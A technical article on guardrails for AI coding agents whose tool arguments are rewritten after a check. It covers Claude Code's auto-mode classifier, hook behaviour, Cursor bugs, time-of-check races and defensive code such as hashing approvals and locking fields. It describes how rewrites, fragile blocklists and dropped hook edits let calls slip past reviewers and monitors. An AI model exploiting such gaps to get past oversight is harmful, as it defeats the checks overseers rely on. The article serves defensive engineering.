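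Testing the final input doesn't help if the rule fails to recognise a forbidden command. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a study that tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. Patterns are also a poor fit for the 1,000-row limit, because checking it requires comparing numbers. A team could instead set an ask rule for the whole export tool, so that a person decides whether to allow each export.

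Docker Agent, another agent runtime, reduces the need for a second check by rewriting the arguments first. According to Docker, its `tool_input_transform` hook runs before the guards, permission rules and safety classification.

### A model as the reviewer

In Claude Code's auto mode, a model called the *classifier* reviews tool calls and can block them, for example if they go beyond what the user requested. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, Claude Code first applies the user's rules, then approves read-only actions and most file edits in the working directory, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier.

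Claude Code can send the classifier a separate request for each review, or it can have the server do the review as part of the request to the main model. The second method avoids an extra request, but the server reviews the input Claude wrote, before any hook has changed it.

Suppose that `export_rows` is an MCP tool and that a hook fills in a missing `row_limit` without returning a decision. With server review, the sequence can be:

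1. Claude writes a call with no `row_limit`, and the server approves it.
2. The hook sets `row_limit` to 5,000.
3. Claude Code denies the call because the server has not reviewed the new input.
4. Claude issues the call again, this time with a `row_limit` of 5,000, and the server reviews that version.
5. The hook runs again. It can deny the call or send it to the permission prompt, but Claude Code drops any new rewrite.

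If the server approves the repeated call and nothing else stops it, the tool receives what the server reviewed. This works only if Claude repeats the changed input exactly in its next response. If Claude repeated the original call instead, the hook would change it again and Claude Code could deny it again.

Claude has to write the changed input itself in this procedure, so a hook that adds a secret, such as a password, would have to reveal it to the model before the server could review the final call. The procedure is therefore better suited to rewrites that add a default value.

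The denial in step 3 is not a judgment that the export is unsafe. Anthropic advises users to act only if Claude reports that auto mode couldn't check the call. They can then turn off the hook, or switch to manual mode and approve the call themselves.

There are several exceptions to this sequence:

- In terminal and VS Code sessions with a direct connection to Anthropic's API, a script hook from the settings or a plugin's hooks file can change shell commands and file edits without this denial.
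- That exemption may not apply if a hook changed an earlier call in the same response, or if a shell command asks to run outside the sandbox.
- Claude Code can also deny later calls in the same response that no hook changed. The reason may be that the server reviewed them on the assumption that the earlier call would run as written.
- A hook that returns "allow" with its new input is asking Claude Code to approve that version, so the hook's author takes on much of the reviewer's responsibility.

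The first exception covers many everyday rewrites, including wrapping a command in a sandbox. A team that needs a firm limit on these rewrites should use deny and ask rules.

Even when the server reviews the final version, it may not enforce the team's policy. A classifier has no basis for blocking a 5,000-row export unless its input includes the 1,000-row limit. If a user states the limit in the conversation, the classifier will treat it as a reason to block larger exports. But Claude Code may lose that message when it shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a guarantee.

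The classifier also blocks some commands because it can't determine their final values, such as a forced deletion of a folder whose path is in a shell variable never defined in the conversation. Claude can clear the block by writing the actual path into the command, which gives the classifier the value that the shell will use.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex can also use a model to answer approval requests. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this changes the reviewer without expanding what the sandbox allows. The model reviews only actions that would otherwise wait for a person, such as edits outside the permitted folders.

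### A person as the reviewer

A Claude Code hook can return "ask" with its new input, and the permission prompt then shows the user the modified version. For the export, the user would see a `row_limit` of 5,000 that the model never wrote. A label on the prompt also shows whether the hook came from a settings file, a plugin or a skill.

A team has to test that the prompt appears. In *preToolUse hook updated_input silently discarded for Write tool (file creation/edit)*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that a hook returned "ask" but the file edit went ahead without a prompt.

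An application built on Claude Code can show its own approval prompt while `PermissionRequest` hooks run, and Claude Code applies whichever decision comes first. A hook could therefore approve a changed input while a person is still reading the earlier one.

People also miss dangerous commands that are in plain view. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers in which researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode caught 89%. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than on their own projects, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Still, the result is a reason to keep fixed rules after adding a permission prompt.

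### Tying an approval to the exact arguments

An approval is safest when it covers one specific version of a call. Auto mode applies this to approvals users give in conversation. "You can force-push" doesn't clear a blocked push, because the user has to name the specific danger, such as the branch. An approval that does name it normally covers only that one action.

A program can enforce the same principle with a *hash*, a short value that it computes from the data. With a modern hash function such as SHA-256, changing any part of the data gives a different hash for all practical purposes. The program computes a hash of the arguments that the reviewer approves, then computes it again just before the tool runs:

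```python
import hashlib
import json

def fingerprint(call_id, tool_name, args):
    text = json.dumps([call_id, tool_name, args], sort_keys=True)
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()

def run_approved(call_id, tool_name, args, approved_hash, tool):
    frozen = json.loads(json.dumps(args))
    if fingerprint(call_id, tool_name, frozen) != approved_hash:
        raise PermissionError("the call changed after approval")
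    return tool(**frozen)
```

If a person approves a limit of 800 rows and a tenant setting later raises it to 5,000, the hashes differ and the export stops. The hash also covers the tool's name, so redirecting the call to `export_archive` invalidates the approval. Including the call's identifier in the hash prevents the agent from reusing an approval for a later call. The program also has to mark the approval as used so that the same call can't run twice.

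`run_approved` copies the arguments before checking them so that other code with access to the original object can't change them between the comparison and the tool's start. Sorting the keys gives two objects the same hash when they have the same fields in a different order. Python would still write 800 and 800.0 differently, so the program would reject one as a changed version of the other, which is inconvenient but safe.

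The program also has to protect the stored hash. If the agent can edit the file that contains the hash, it could substitute the hash of a different call. The approval service can prevent this by signing the hash with a key that the agent's code can't read.

A hash check is stricter than the rule it protects, because it stops the call if a later step cuts 800 rows to 500, even though both are within the 1,000-row limit. The simplest arrangement is to finish all the rewrites, show the reviewer the result and hash that version. If another rewrite has to follow, the program needs a new approval.

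An approval can also cover a set of values instead of one exact call. When a sandboxed command needs network access in auto mode, Claude lists the hosts with the command, and the classifier reviews them together. The approved list applies only to that command. Claude Code checks each connection against the list when the command tries to make it, so the command can't connect to an unlisted host even if the host's address appears only at run time.

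*Hooks and input mutation* recommends recording each rewrite for later investigation, with references to the old and new inputs, the changed fields and the code responsible.

### Delay, repeated prompts and loops

A second check is quick if it only compares a number with a limit, but slower if it calls a model. When Claude Code sends its own classifier requests, each one contains part of the conversation and adds a round trip before the action runs. Server review avoids that separate request, but if a hook changes the call and Claude Code denies it, Claude has to produce another response.

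Developers can limit this overhead by reviewing only some calls. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions within OpenAI, published by the company, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 went to the automatic reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 actions.

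Repeated checks can also cause loops. If the final check refuses a `row_limit` that a rewrite added, the model may send the same call again and get the same refusal. A refusal message with an instruction to supply a `row_limit` of 1,000 or less would help the model correct the call.

Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to prompting the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total. It stops the turn if the server returns no verdict for ten responses in a row. Denials caused by a hook's change don't count towards those ten, so this limit wouldn't stop a model that kept repeating the original export call. The rule that drops further rewrites prevents a different loop, in which the hook keeps changing a call that Claude has already corrected.

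Rewrites can also loop without the model. A runtime might repeat them until a full round changes nothing, then check the result. It needs a limit on the number of rounds:

```python
import copy

def settle_and_check(args, rewrites, check, max_rounds=3):
    for _ in range(max_rounds):
        before = copy.deepcopy(args)
        for rewrite in rewrites:
            args = rewrite(args)
        if args == before:
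            return check(args), args
    return "refuse", None
```

The table shows what happens to two earlier examples. In the first, one step cuts values above 500 and the next fills in a missing limit with 5,000. In the second, two steps each add 300.

| Raw `row_limit` | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| missing | 5,000 | 500 | 500 | settles, and the check allows 500 |
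| 600 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 2,400 | never settles, so the runtime refuses |

Repeating the rewrites corrects for the bad order in the first example because the cutting step can run again. The cap stops the rewrites in the second example. When the runtime reaches the cap, it has to refuse the call, because running the latest version would let through arguments that are still changing and haven't been checked. Kubernetes also limits its extra rounds, but its validating phase still checks the final object.

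If the cap on rounds is low, the runtime can refuse calls that would have settled. With a maximum of two rounds, it would refuse the first call even though that call's limit had already reached 500, because no round would be left to confirm that nothing else changed.

### When the arguments stay the same but the world changes

A hash can confirm that the tool still receives `{"table": "customers", "row_limit": 800}`, but not that the `customers` table still contains what it did when someone approved the export. If an administrator adds a column of bank details after the approval, the same arguments export more sensitive data.

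The risk grows with the delay. When a Claude Code hook defers a call, the session can stay on disk for 30 days by default before Claude Code deletes it. When the session resumes, Claude Code runs the hook again for the same call, so the hook can check the current state instead of relying on an earlier result.

This is the time-of-check to time-of-use problem described earlier for Linux. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied it in agents that read something with one tool call and act on it with another. Their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, adapts tasks from AgentDojo, a test framework with simulated banking, Slack, travel and workspace environments. They removed prompt-injection tasks and tasks with fewer than two tool calls from AgentDojo's 97 tasks, which left 66. They classed 56 of these as vulnerable, meaning that an earlier call read something and a later one assumed it hadn't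 changed.

The researchers used GPT-4o as the main model and tested three defences:

- **Prompt rewriting** changes the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53 and made no safe plan vulnerable.
- **State integrity monitoring** uses a model to label risky pairs of tools in advance, then stops the agent if it is about to complete one of those pairs. It detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in AgentDojo's reference solutions, but only 14% in the plans the agent produced.
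- **Tool fusing** combines a risky pair into one tool, so that the agent doesn't stop to interpret the first result. In the Slack environment, this reduced the average gap between the two calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three defences, the share of executed *trajectories* (the sequences of actions an agent carried out) that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three of the 66 tasks. The 12% must also use a different measure from the hand-labelled plans, since 55 of those 66 plans (83%) were vulnerable. The study therefore gives only weak evidence that the combination makes agents much safer. It also labels possible races rather than counting successful attacks.

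The shorter gap is a clearer result. In the combined test, it fell by 95%, from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. But another program can still change the data during those 0.08 seconds unless the fused tool locks the data. If the second call takes its arguments from the first call's result, a guardrail that runs before the fused tool can't check those arguments, so the check has to run inside the tool, between the two operations.

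Research on this problem in agents is still sparse. Rashidi sorted 39 papers on the security of agents' execution environments by main topic and placed only two under time-of-check to time-of-use. According to the survey, researchers studying the Model Context Protocol deal with the same underlying problem, but the two groups work separately.

Rashidi also describes a flaw, since fixed, in Claude Code that resembles such a race. Versions before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the trust dialog, so the code might already have run by the time the user refused.

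Where the tool's backend allows it, a developer can close the gap by putting the check and the action in one operation. Suppose an agent confirms that order 17 has not been refunded, then records a refund. A database can test the condition again as it makes the change:

```sql
UPDATE orders
SET refunded = true
WHERE id = 17 AND refunded = false;
```

If another process has already recorded the refund, this command changes no rows, and the tool should not send money. For the export, the approval could include the version number of the table's structure, and the tool could run only if that number had not changed.

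The system can instead run some actions in a way it can undo. Rashidi describes a sandbox that groups an agent's actions into reversible units, and its developers reported that every rollback in their own tests succeeded. A rollback can restore a deleted file, but it can't recall customer records that the agent has already sent to another company.

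## Putting the decision in the guardrail

Reviewing a call again after a rewrite takes time, and in Claude Code some rewrites never get a second review. A team can rely less on that review if the guardrail's first decision already holds for the arguments the tool will receive. Six design principles help with this, and each has a drawback.

### Refuse the call instead of repairing it later

Refusing a request for 5,000 rows in the guardrail is safer than letting it through and relying on `cut_limit`, which runs later and reduces any large `row_limit` to 500. That repair works only if `cut_limit` runs, runs after every step that can raise the limit, and the runtime uses its output. Another developer can reorder the steps, a crash or a setting such as Relay's `break_chain` can skip one, and the runtime can lose the output.

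That happened in the code editor Cursor. Cursor's documentation describes `updated_input`, a field that a hook can return, as "Modified tool input to use instead". *preToolUse hook updated_input silently discarded for Write tool (file creation/edit)* describes a test in which a hook replaced the text of a new file with a marker. Cursor logged the replacement correctly, then wrote the original text to disk. A member of Cursor's staff reproduced the fault. For file writes, Cursor applied a hook's change to the file's path but dropped any change to its content. Changes to shell commands worked.

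If the hook had been meant to remove a password, the log would have shown a successful redaction while the password was on disk. The staff member suggested two workarounds. A second hook can rewrite the file after Cursor saves it, but the original text will be on disk briefly. If that is unacceptable, the first hook can deny the write and tell the agent to retry with corrected content.

Cursor users reported similar losses elsewhere. In *`preToolUse` hook `updated_input` is silently ignored for the `Task` tool*, a hook added a secret code to a subagent's instructions. The user barred the subagent from reading files and asked it for the code, but it didn't know of one. Another thread, *Bug*, describes a hook that tried to rewrite the user's prompt, which Cursor doesn't support. Cursor accepts unknown fields in a hook's output, so it ignored the rewrite without rejecting the response. When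 the same hook denied a prompt, Cursor blocked it. In *Support authoritative `allow`, `deny`, and `ask` verdicts from hooks*, ragnoroct complains more generally that only "deny" meaningfully changes what runs.

A runtime can handle a lost repair more safely by rejecting the request. According to LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API*, LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many model providers, does this when a guardrail returns rewritten text that it can't match to the parts of certain requests. It returns an error that names the guardrail instead of sending the original text. But LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail* warns that LiteLLM ignores changes a guardrail makes to the existing list of messages, so the repair is lost without an error unless the guardrail returns a new list.

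A repair can also weaken other controls. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for AI applications, connects its guardrails to Claude Code through a hook. When a guardrail rewrites a tool's input, the hook returns "allow" with the new version, so the user doesn't get the usual permission prompt. TrueFoundry chose this behavior on the grounds that the guardrail has already vetted the call. But a guardrail that redacts an email address from an export may not check whether the export should happen at all.

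LiteLLM lets an administrator choose what happens when a model may not use a tool. LiteLLM's *Tool Permission Guardrail* describes two modes:

- `block` rejects the whole request or response with an error. LiteLLM recommends it when an attempt to use the forbidden tool must halt the workflow.
- `rewrite` removes the forbidden tool and lets the rest continue. If the model has already called the tool, LiteLLM replaces the call with text explaining that it was blocked.

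In LiteLLM's example, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo, but the rules don't allow the weather tool. With `block`, the application receives an error, while with `rewrite`, the model answers that it has no live weather data. Despite its name, `rewrite` refuses the forbidden call rather than changing its arguments, so there is no altered call to check. This would be a good way to refuse an `export_rows` call while the agent continues with other work.

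Fiddler, a company that makes monitoring software for AI, has a guardrail that redacts personal data and secrets in ordinary messages. If the guardrail finds them in a tool call's arguments, it always blocks the call, because it can't safely redact inside structured JSON.

Refusing a call also depends on how the guardrail is set to handle its own failures. By default, Cursor lets an action proceed if a hook crashes, times out or returns invalid JSON, so a team that depends on a hook's refusals has to set `failClosed` to `true`. The bigger drawback of refusing is that the user may get an error when a smaller export would have been enough.

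### The case for cutting a value down

A user who asks for 5,000 rows may well prefer 1,000 rows to none. Blocking bad actions is also not enough to get the task done. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that enforcement can intercept up to 94% of individually unsafe actions while agents complete fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. These figures don't show that repairing calls would do better.

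Refusals can also help an agent finish its work. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), small Python checks on tool arguments and database state raised task success on a benchmark by preventing silent damage to the data that would have made the task impossible. A refusal leaves the database unchanged, so the agent can try something else.

Work on *edit automata*, a mathematical model of programs that monitor other programs, gives two standards for comparing refusal with repair. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, treat a monitor as a machine that reads the sequence of actions a program wants to take and outputs the sequence that actually happens. They define four types of monitor by what they can do to that sequence:

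- A *truncation automaton* can only stop the program.
- A *suppression automaton* can also drop a single action and let the program continue.
- An *insertion automaton* can stop the program or add actions.
- An *edit automaton* can do all of these.

To refuse an export, a monitor only has to suppress the call. Replacing a request for 5,000 rows with one for 1,000 requires an edit automaton, because the monitor has to drop one call and insert another. When Cursor discarded the new file content, its hooks could suppress a write but not edit its text. Ligatti and colleagues list among the limits of their model that a monitor may be unable to enforce a policy if it can't manipulate the relevant actions.

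The first standard is *soundness*, which requires everything the monitor outputs to obey the policy. The second is *transparency*, which requires the monitor to preserve the meaning of any sequence that already obeys it. If M(x) is what the pipeline sends to the tool for raw arguments x, and P is the policy, then for a single call:

- Soundness means that P(M(x)) is true for every x. A refusal counts as sending nothing, and sending nothing always obeys the policy.
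- Transparency means that if P(x) is true, M(x) is equivalent to x.

Transparency is stricter than the earlier condition that a rewrite preserve the rule. A rewrite that cuts 800 rows to 500 keeps the call within a 1,000-row maximum, but it isn't transparent because it changes a call that was already acceptable.

The table applies both standards to several designs. A call with no limit counts as breaking the policy because this pipeline sets a missing limit to 5,000.

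| Pipeline | No limit | 800 | 5,000 | Sound? | Transparent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check, then fill in 5,000 | 5,000 | 800 | refused | no | yes |
| Fill, then cut to 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | yes | no |
| Fill, then cut to 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 | yes | yes |
| Fill, then refuse above 1,000 | refused | 800 | refused | yes | yes |
| Refuse every export | refused | refused | refused | yes | no |

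Refusing every export is what Ligatti and colleagues call *conservative* enforcement, which is sound but need not be transparent. They note that a monitor can enforce any policy this way, though often uselessly. Enforcement that is both sound and transparent is *effective*. They also define *precise* enforcement, in which the monitor accepts each action of a valid sequence before it considers the next. This suits interactive programs, which need the result of one action before they continue. An agent usually works this way too, so a guardrail can't wait to see the agent's next action before it decides whether to allow an export.

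Ligatti and colleagues also require a policy to treat equivalent sequences alike. If a missing limit and a limit of 5,000 produce the same export, a policy must allow both or forbid both. The original `export_rows` guardrail allows one and forbids the other, so it fails this requirement even if we ignore the order of checks and rewrites.

Cutting to 1,000 and refusing above 1,000 both meet the two standards, which let the monitor handle a bad call in any way as long as the result obeys the policy. Cutting works well for search results or a preview, where a shorter list is still useful. Refusing is better when someone will treat the export as complete, as with a list of customers to notify about a product recall.

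A team that chooses to cut the limit should do so before the guardrail runs, so that the guardrail checks the reduced value. If `cut_limit` then crashes or the runtime discards its output, the guardrail receives the original 5,000 and rejects it. The tool's result should also include a note that it contains only the first 1,000 rows.

### Test the value the tool will receive

The second principle is to give the guardrail access to the default. The guardrail calls the function that fills it in, then tests the result:

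```python
def fill_row_limit(args):
    return {"row_limit": 5000, **args}

def cap_rows(args):
    limit = fill_row_limit(args)["row_limit"]
    if limit > 1000:
        return "Set row_limit to 1000 or less (if omitted, it is 5000)."
    return None
```

`fill_row_limit` builds a new dictionary, so calling it doesn't alter the real arguments. This works even in NeMo Relay, where guardrails always run before rewrites, because `cap_rows` calculates what the later step will produce. It also fixes the confusing error message, since the model learns where the 5,000 came from.

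The function runs once in the guardrail and again in the pipeline, so it must have no side effects and must return the same answer both times. If the default comes from a table of tenant settings, the program should read the setting once and pass the value to both calls.

The main risk is that the guardrail and the pipeline end up with different versions of the function. Suppose the guardrail runs in a separate service, and its developer copies `fill_row_limit` into that service while the default is 500. Another team later raises the default to 5,000 in the pipeline. The guardrail still calculates 500 and approves the call, but the tool exports 5,000 rows. A reviewer could easily miss this because the guardrail appears to handle the default.

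Functions written for the same purpose often behave differently. Hooimeijer and colleagues compared seven versions of HTMLEncode and found that 15 of the 21 possible pairs differed on at least one input. Three of the versions were by freelance programmers who worked from the same English specification, yet no two of those three were equivalent. For example, one escaped the hyphen and another didn't. The version in Microsoft's AntiXSS library 2.0 escaped single quotes, but the one in Microsoft's System.Net library didn't, a difference that can allow an attack on a web page.

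Importing a shared function is better than copying it, but two services can still run different releases of the library. It is safest to run the guardrail and the rewrite in the same process. Even then, `cap_rows` accounts only for the rewrites it calls. If someone adds a tenant setting to the pipeline, the guardrail's author has to add it to the calculation too, so this principle works best when one team owns both the guardrail and the pipeline.

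### Normalise before the guardrail

A rewrite that only puts values into a standard form can usually run before the guardrail. Suppose a second rule forbids exporting the `salaries` table. The model writes `Salaries`, the guardrail finds no match, and a later step converts the name to lower case, so the export goes through. Converting the name first lets the guardrail match it and block the export.

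The Open Source Security Foundation's guide to CWE-180 gives a Python example that normalises text too late. The program searches a string for characters that suggest an attempt to leave a folder, and normalises the string only when it writes a warning to the log. A string that uses Unicode characters resembling full stops and slashes passes the search, so the program never reaches the line that would have converted them. The corrected version normalises the string first and then searches the result.

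The guardrail also has to use the same form of Unicode normalisation as the software that finally reads the value. In the foundation's example, NFKC converts a look-alike dot into an ordinary full stop, while NFC leaves it unchanged. A guardrail that uses NFC would therefore miss a name that a later NFKC step changes.

For `export_rows`, the normalising step could convert the table's name to lower case and a `row_limit` of `"800"` to a number. Converting the limit also prevents the crash described earlier, when Python compared text with the number 1,000. Like the Linux manual, the foundation recommends listing what is allowed, which reduces the harm from a missed spelling. If the guardrail permits only `customers` and `orders`, it refuses `Salaries` without a rule for that spelling.

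NeMo Relay makes this principle harder to follow. NVIDIA recommends using request intercepts to normalise tool arguments, but these intercepts run after the guardrails. A developer who wants the guardrails to check normalised arguments has to normalise them in the application before passing the call to Relay.

Normalising first also means that the guardrail no longer receives exactly what the model wrote. Rules about the model's own text, such as the one that refuses any `tenant_id` from the model, still need the original. The draft standard in *hooks and input mutation* therefore keeps separate versions. The original, `model_input`, must never change in place. Hooks that need normalised paths work on another version, `observable_input`, or return a new one. Keeping both takes more storage, and developers have to choose the right version for each rule.

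### Refuse a missing field that a later step would fill

The simplest fix for `export_rows` is to require the model to state the limit:

```python
def cap_rows(args):
    limit = args.get("row_limit")
    if limit is None:
        return "State a row_limit of 1000 or less."
    if limit > 1000:
        return "row_limit must be 1000 or less."
    return None
```

This guardrail doesn't depend on the default limit. The filling step's default can change from 5,000 to 50,000 without affecting any approved call, because every approved call already has a limit.

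Saltzer and Schroeder give a general reason for this design in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their principle of *fail-safe defaults*, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is that a system should refuse access unless it finds a reason to permit it. They argue that a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to block something legitimate, so someone soon complains, while a mistake in a mechanism that looks for forbidden things tends to let one through, which nobody may notice. The original `cap_rows` looks for forbidden limits, so it lets a missing limit through.

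A guardrail can also receive an empty field because of a fault in the runtime. In *preToolUse hook drops line range parameters (offset/limit) on ReadFile tool calls (v3.2.18)*, a Cursor user reported that the agent had set `offset` and `limit` to choose which lines of a file to read, but the hook received `null` for both. If the same fault affected `export_rows`, the original guardrail would approve a call for 5,000 rows because it never received the number. The stricter guardrail would refuse every export, including valid ones, which would be inconvenient but would lead the team to the fault on the first day.

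In normal use, the drawback is an extra response from the model whenever it leaves out the field. The developer can avoid most of these extra responses by marking `row_limit` as required in the tool's schema and stating the maximum in its description, so that the model includes a suitable number the first time. The guardrail should still refuse a missing value, because the runtime may not validate every call against the schema.

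Requiring the field doesn't stop a later step, such as a tenant setting, from changing it.

### Lock the fields that the guardrail has checked

The fifth principle prevents such changes by barring later rewrites from changing any field the guardrail's decision depends on. Other fields can still change. For a policy that covers the table and the number of rows, the application can wrap the tool like this:

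```python
import copy

CHECKED_FIELDS = ("table", "row_limit")

def lock_fields(approved, tool):
    approved = copy.deepcopy(approved)

    def run(final):
        for field in CHECKED_FIELDS:
            if final.get(field) != approved.get(field):
                raise PermissionError(f"{field} changed after the check")
        return tool(**final)

    return run
```

In NeMo Relay, the application supplies both the arguments and the callback that runs the tool, so it can call `lock_fields` with the arguments it is about to submit and give Relay the returned function as the callback. If a request or execution intercept changes `row_limit` from 800 to 5,000, the comparison fails and the export doesn't run. An intercept can still change `format` from `csv` to `json`, a harmless change that the earlier hash check would block because it covers the whole call.

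The copy matters because rewrites sometimes modify an object in place. Without `deepcopy`, `approved` and `final` could be the same object, in which case the comparison would always succeed.

A runtime could instead check each rewrite's output as soon as it arrives and stop the call if a locked field has changed. It shouldn't silently discard the change and continue, because a rewrite that lowers a tenant's limit to 300 may be there for a good reason. Discarding it would lose a repair, as Cursor did.

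This principle forbids safe changes along with dangerous ones. The tenant's limit of 300 would satisfy the 1,000-row policy, but the lock still stops the call. Such settings have to be applied before the guardrail runs, which may be impossible if they come from another company's plugin. Developers also have to keep the list of fields up to date. If the policy later allows more rows for JSON than for CSV, a developer has to add `format` to the list, or a rewrite could change the format after the check.

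### Check once more inside the tool

All the principles so far depend on assumptions about the pipeline. The last one puts a check at the point where the export happens:

```python
MAX_ROWS = 1000

def export_rows(table, format, row_limit):
    if row_limit is None or row_limit > MAX_ROWS:
        raise PermissionError(f"row_limit must be {MAX_ROWS} or less")
    return run_query(table, format, row_limit)
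```

Only the code inside this function runs after the check, so the order of earlier steps no longer matters for this rule. The function also has no default for `row_limit`, so if no earlier step supplies a value, Python raises an error before the query starts.

Saltzer and Schroeder called the underlying principle *complete mediation*: every access to every object must be checked for authority. They were sceptical of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If anyone's authority changes, the system has to update every remembered result. A pipeline that checks the raw arguments and runs the tool with different ones has a similar problem, because it applies a remembered approval to a call it never checked.

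A guardrail that runs as a hook can be missing when an agent starts. According to Cursor's documentation, its cloud agents sometimes begin in a read-only environment, and no hooks run during those turns. Hooks in a user's home folder never run in the cloud. A developer could test a guardrail on a laptop, then start the same agent in the cloud without it. Putting the check inside `export_rows` avoids this problem because the check then runs wherever the agent does.

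The check protects only exports that go through the function. If the agent also has a shell and the database password, it can query the `customers` table directly. Saltzer and Schroeder address this problem with a *protected subsystem*, a collection of programs and data in which only those programs can access the data directly, and outsiders can call the programs only at specified entry points. For `export_rows`, the export service should have the database credentials, but the agent's shell should not.

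A late refusal wastes the work of the earlier steps, so the check inside the tool should supplement the early guardrail instead of replacing it. The tool may also lack information it needs to apply the policy. For example, if managers can export more rows than other staff, the application has to pass the user's role to the tool in a way the model can't alter. A team that can't edit a tool can put the check in a wrapper around it, but then has to make sure nothing calls the tool directly.

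Copies of the rule can become inconsistent, as copies of a rewrite can. Importing `MAX_ROWS` and the comparison from one place avoids this. Saltzer and Schroeder also advise keeping protection mechanisms small and simple, because ordinary use rarely exposes their faults and people have to read the code to find them. A comparison with 1,000 is easy to inspect. A team that can make only one change to `export_rows` should add this check, because it applies the rule itself to the final arguments. The field lock can also stop an unexpected rewrite, but it only compares the final arguments with the approved ones, so it depends on the guardrail having judged those correctly.

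Saltzer and Schroeder regarded their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to review that part of a design carefully. The same is true here, and a tool that only reads the time doesn't need six layers of protection.

### Testing the arguments the tool receives

NVIDIA suggests validating NeMo Relay middleware with one allowed request, which should return the same result as before, and one rejected request, which should fail before the tool runs. For `export_rows`, a developer would probably try limits of 800 and 5,000. The original pipeline passes both tests because the guardrail allows the first request and refuses the second, but neither request omits the limit.

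Adding a test for the missing limit would expose this flaw but not the next one. A *property test* instead states something that must always be true, then tries many generated inputs. Here the property is that whatever the tool receives obeys the rule:

```python
import random

MISSING = object()

def obeys(args):
    limit = args.get("row_limit")
    return isinstance(limit, int) and limit <= 1000

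def test_exports(run_pipeline):
    for _ in range(1000):
        raw = {"table": "customers",
               "format": random.choice(["csv", "json"])}
        limit = random.choice(
            [MISSING, None, 1000, 1001, random.randint(0, 10000)])
        if limit is not MISSING:
            raw["row_limit"] = limit

        received = []
        run_pipeline("export_rows", dict(raw), received.append)

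        for final in received:
            assert obeys(final), (raw, final)
        if obeys(raw):
            assert len(received) == 1
            assert received[0]["row_limit"] == raw["row_limit"]
```

`run_pipeline` stands for a function that runs the real guardrails and argument rewrites but replaces the tool with `received.append`, which saves the final arguments. If the pipeline blocks the call, the `received` list stays empty.

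The first assertion tests soundness. It fails on the original pipeline when the limit is missing, because the tool receives 5,000. It also fails when the model sets `row_limit` to `null`. The guardrail treats `null` as missing and approves the call, but the filling step doesn't replace it because the field is present. The tool then receives no usable limit, and its behavior depends on how it was implemented. The guardrail that refuses missing fields catches both cases, because Python's `get` returns `None` for each.

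The last two assertions test transparency. Without them, a pipeline that refused every export would pass the test. They also fail if `cut_limit` reduces an acceptable 800 to 500. If the team wants that reduction, it should change the stated rule to 500, so that the guardrail, the rewrite and the test all use the same limit.

The test has to capture the arguments after the last point where they can be rewritten. In NeMo Relay, that means replacing the callback with one that records them, because an execution intercept can still change the arguments after the start event, or after another intercept has read them.

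A thousand random calls can still miss a rare fault, and the test covers only the configuration it runs with. The team should repeat the test with each tenant's settings and with each rewrite deliberately made to fail. The test should also run whenever a rewrite changes, even if the guardrail hasn't.

### Proving that rewrites behave

For some rewrites, a program can check every possible input instead of a sample. BEK, the tool that Hooimeijer and colleagues built for sanitizers in 2011, translates each sanitizer into a *symbolic finite transducer*, a machine that reads a string one character at a time, moving between a finite number of states and outputting text at each move. A logical formula specifies which characters trigger each move, so one formula can cover thousands of Unicode characters.

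BEK combines these machines to test two properties. To check whether sanitizers A and B commute, it builds one machine that applies A and then B, builds another that applies B and then A, and tests whether the two are equivalent. To check whether A is idempotent, it compares A with a machine that applies A twice. If the machines differ, BEK produces a string that shows the difference, and a developer can turn that string into an ordinary test.

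BEK made all 42 of the earlier commutativity comparisons between HTMLEncode versions in less than a minute. In a separate group of 24 programs, 19 (79%) were idempotent. That proportion depends heavily on the sample, because 17 of the 19 were filters from Internet Explorer 8. None of the seven HTMLEncode versions was idempotent, because they replace `&` with `&amp;`, which contains an `&` that a second run replaces again.

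If the tool repeats a step that isn't idempotent, it can undo an earlier check, just as decoding a web address twice can. `fill_row_limit` is idempotent because the second run finds a limit already there, but a step that adds 300 to the limit isn't, because each run raises it again.

BEK's proofs apply to a sanitizer's translation into BEK, which a person has to get right. The researchers spent about three days translating the seven HTMLEncode versions by hand. They could convert only 17 of 21 Internet Explorer filters, because the other four had to remember an unlimited number of characters. BEK also handles only functions that turn one string into another, so it can't analyse a rewrite that looks up a tenant's settings in a database. For `export_rows`, it could check the step that standardises the table's name, while the property test covers the whole pipeline.

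### Recording each rewrite

Tests can't cover every configuration that people will use, so the log has to show when a rewrite changes an approved call. The draft standard in *hooks and input mutation* recommends a separate record for each change. For the missing limit, it could look like this:

```json
{
  "mutation_id": "change_3",
  "invocation_id": "call_17",
  "source_type": "hook",
  "source_ref": "export.fill_row_limit",
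  "from_input_ref": "input_1",
  "to_input_ref": "input_2",
  "changed_fields": ["row_limit"],
  "reason": "filled in the default",
  "created_at": "2026-12-01T09:30:00Z"
}
```

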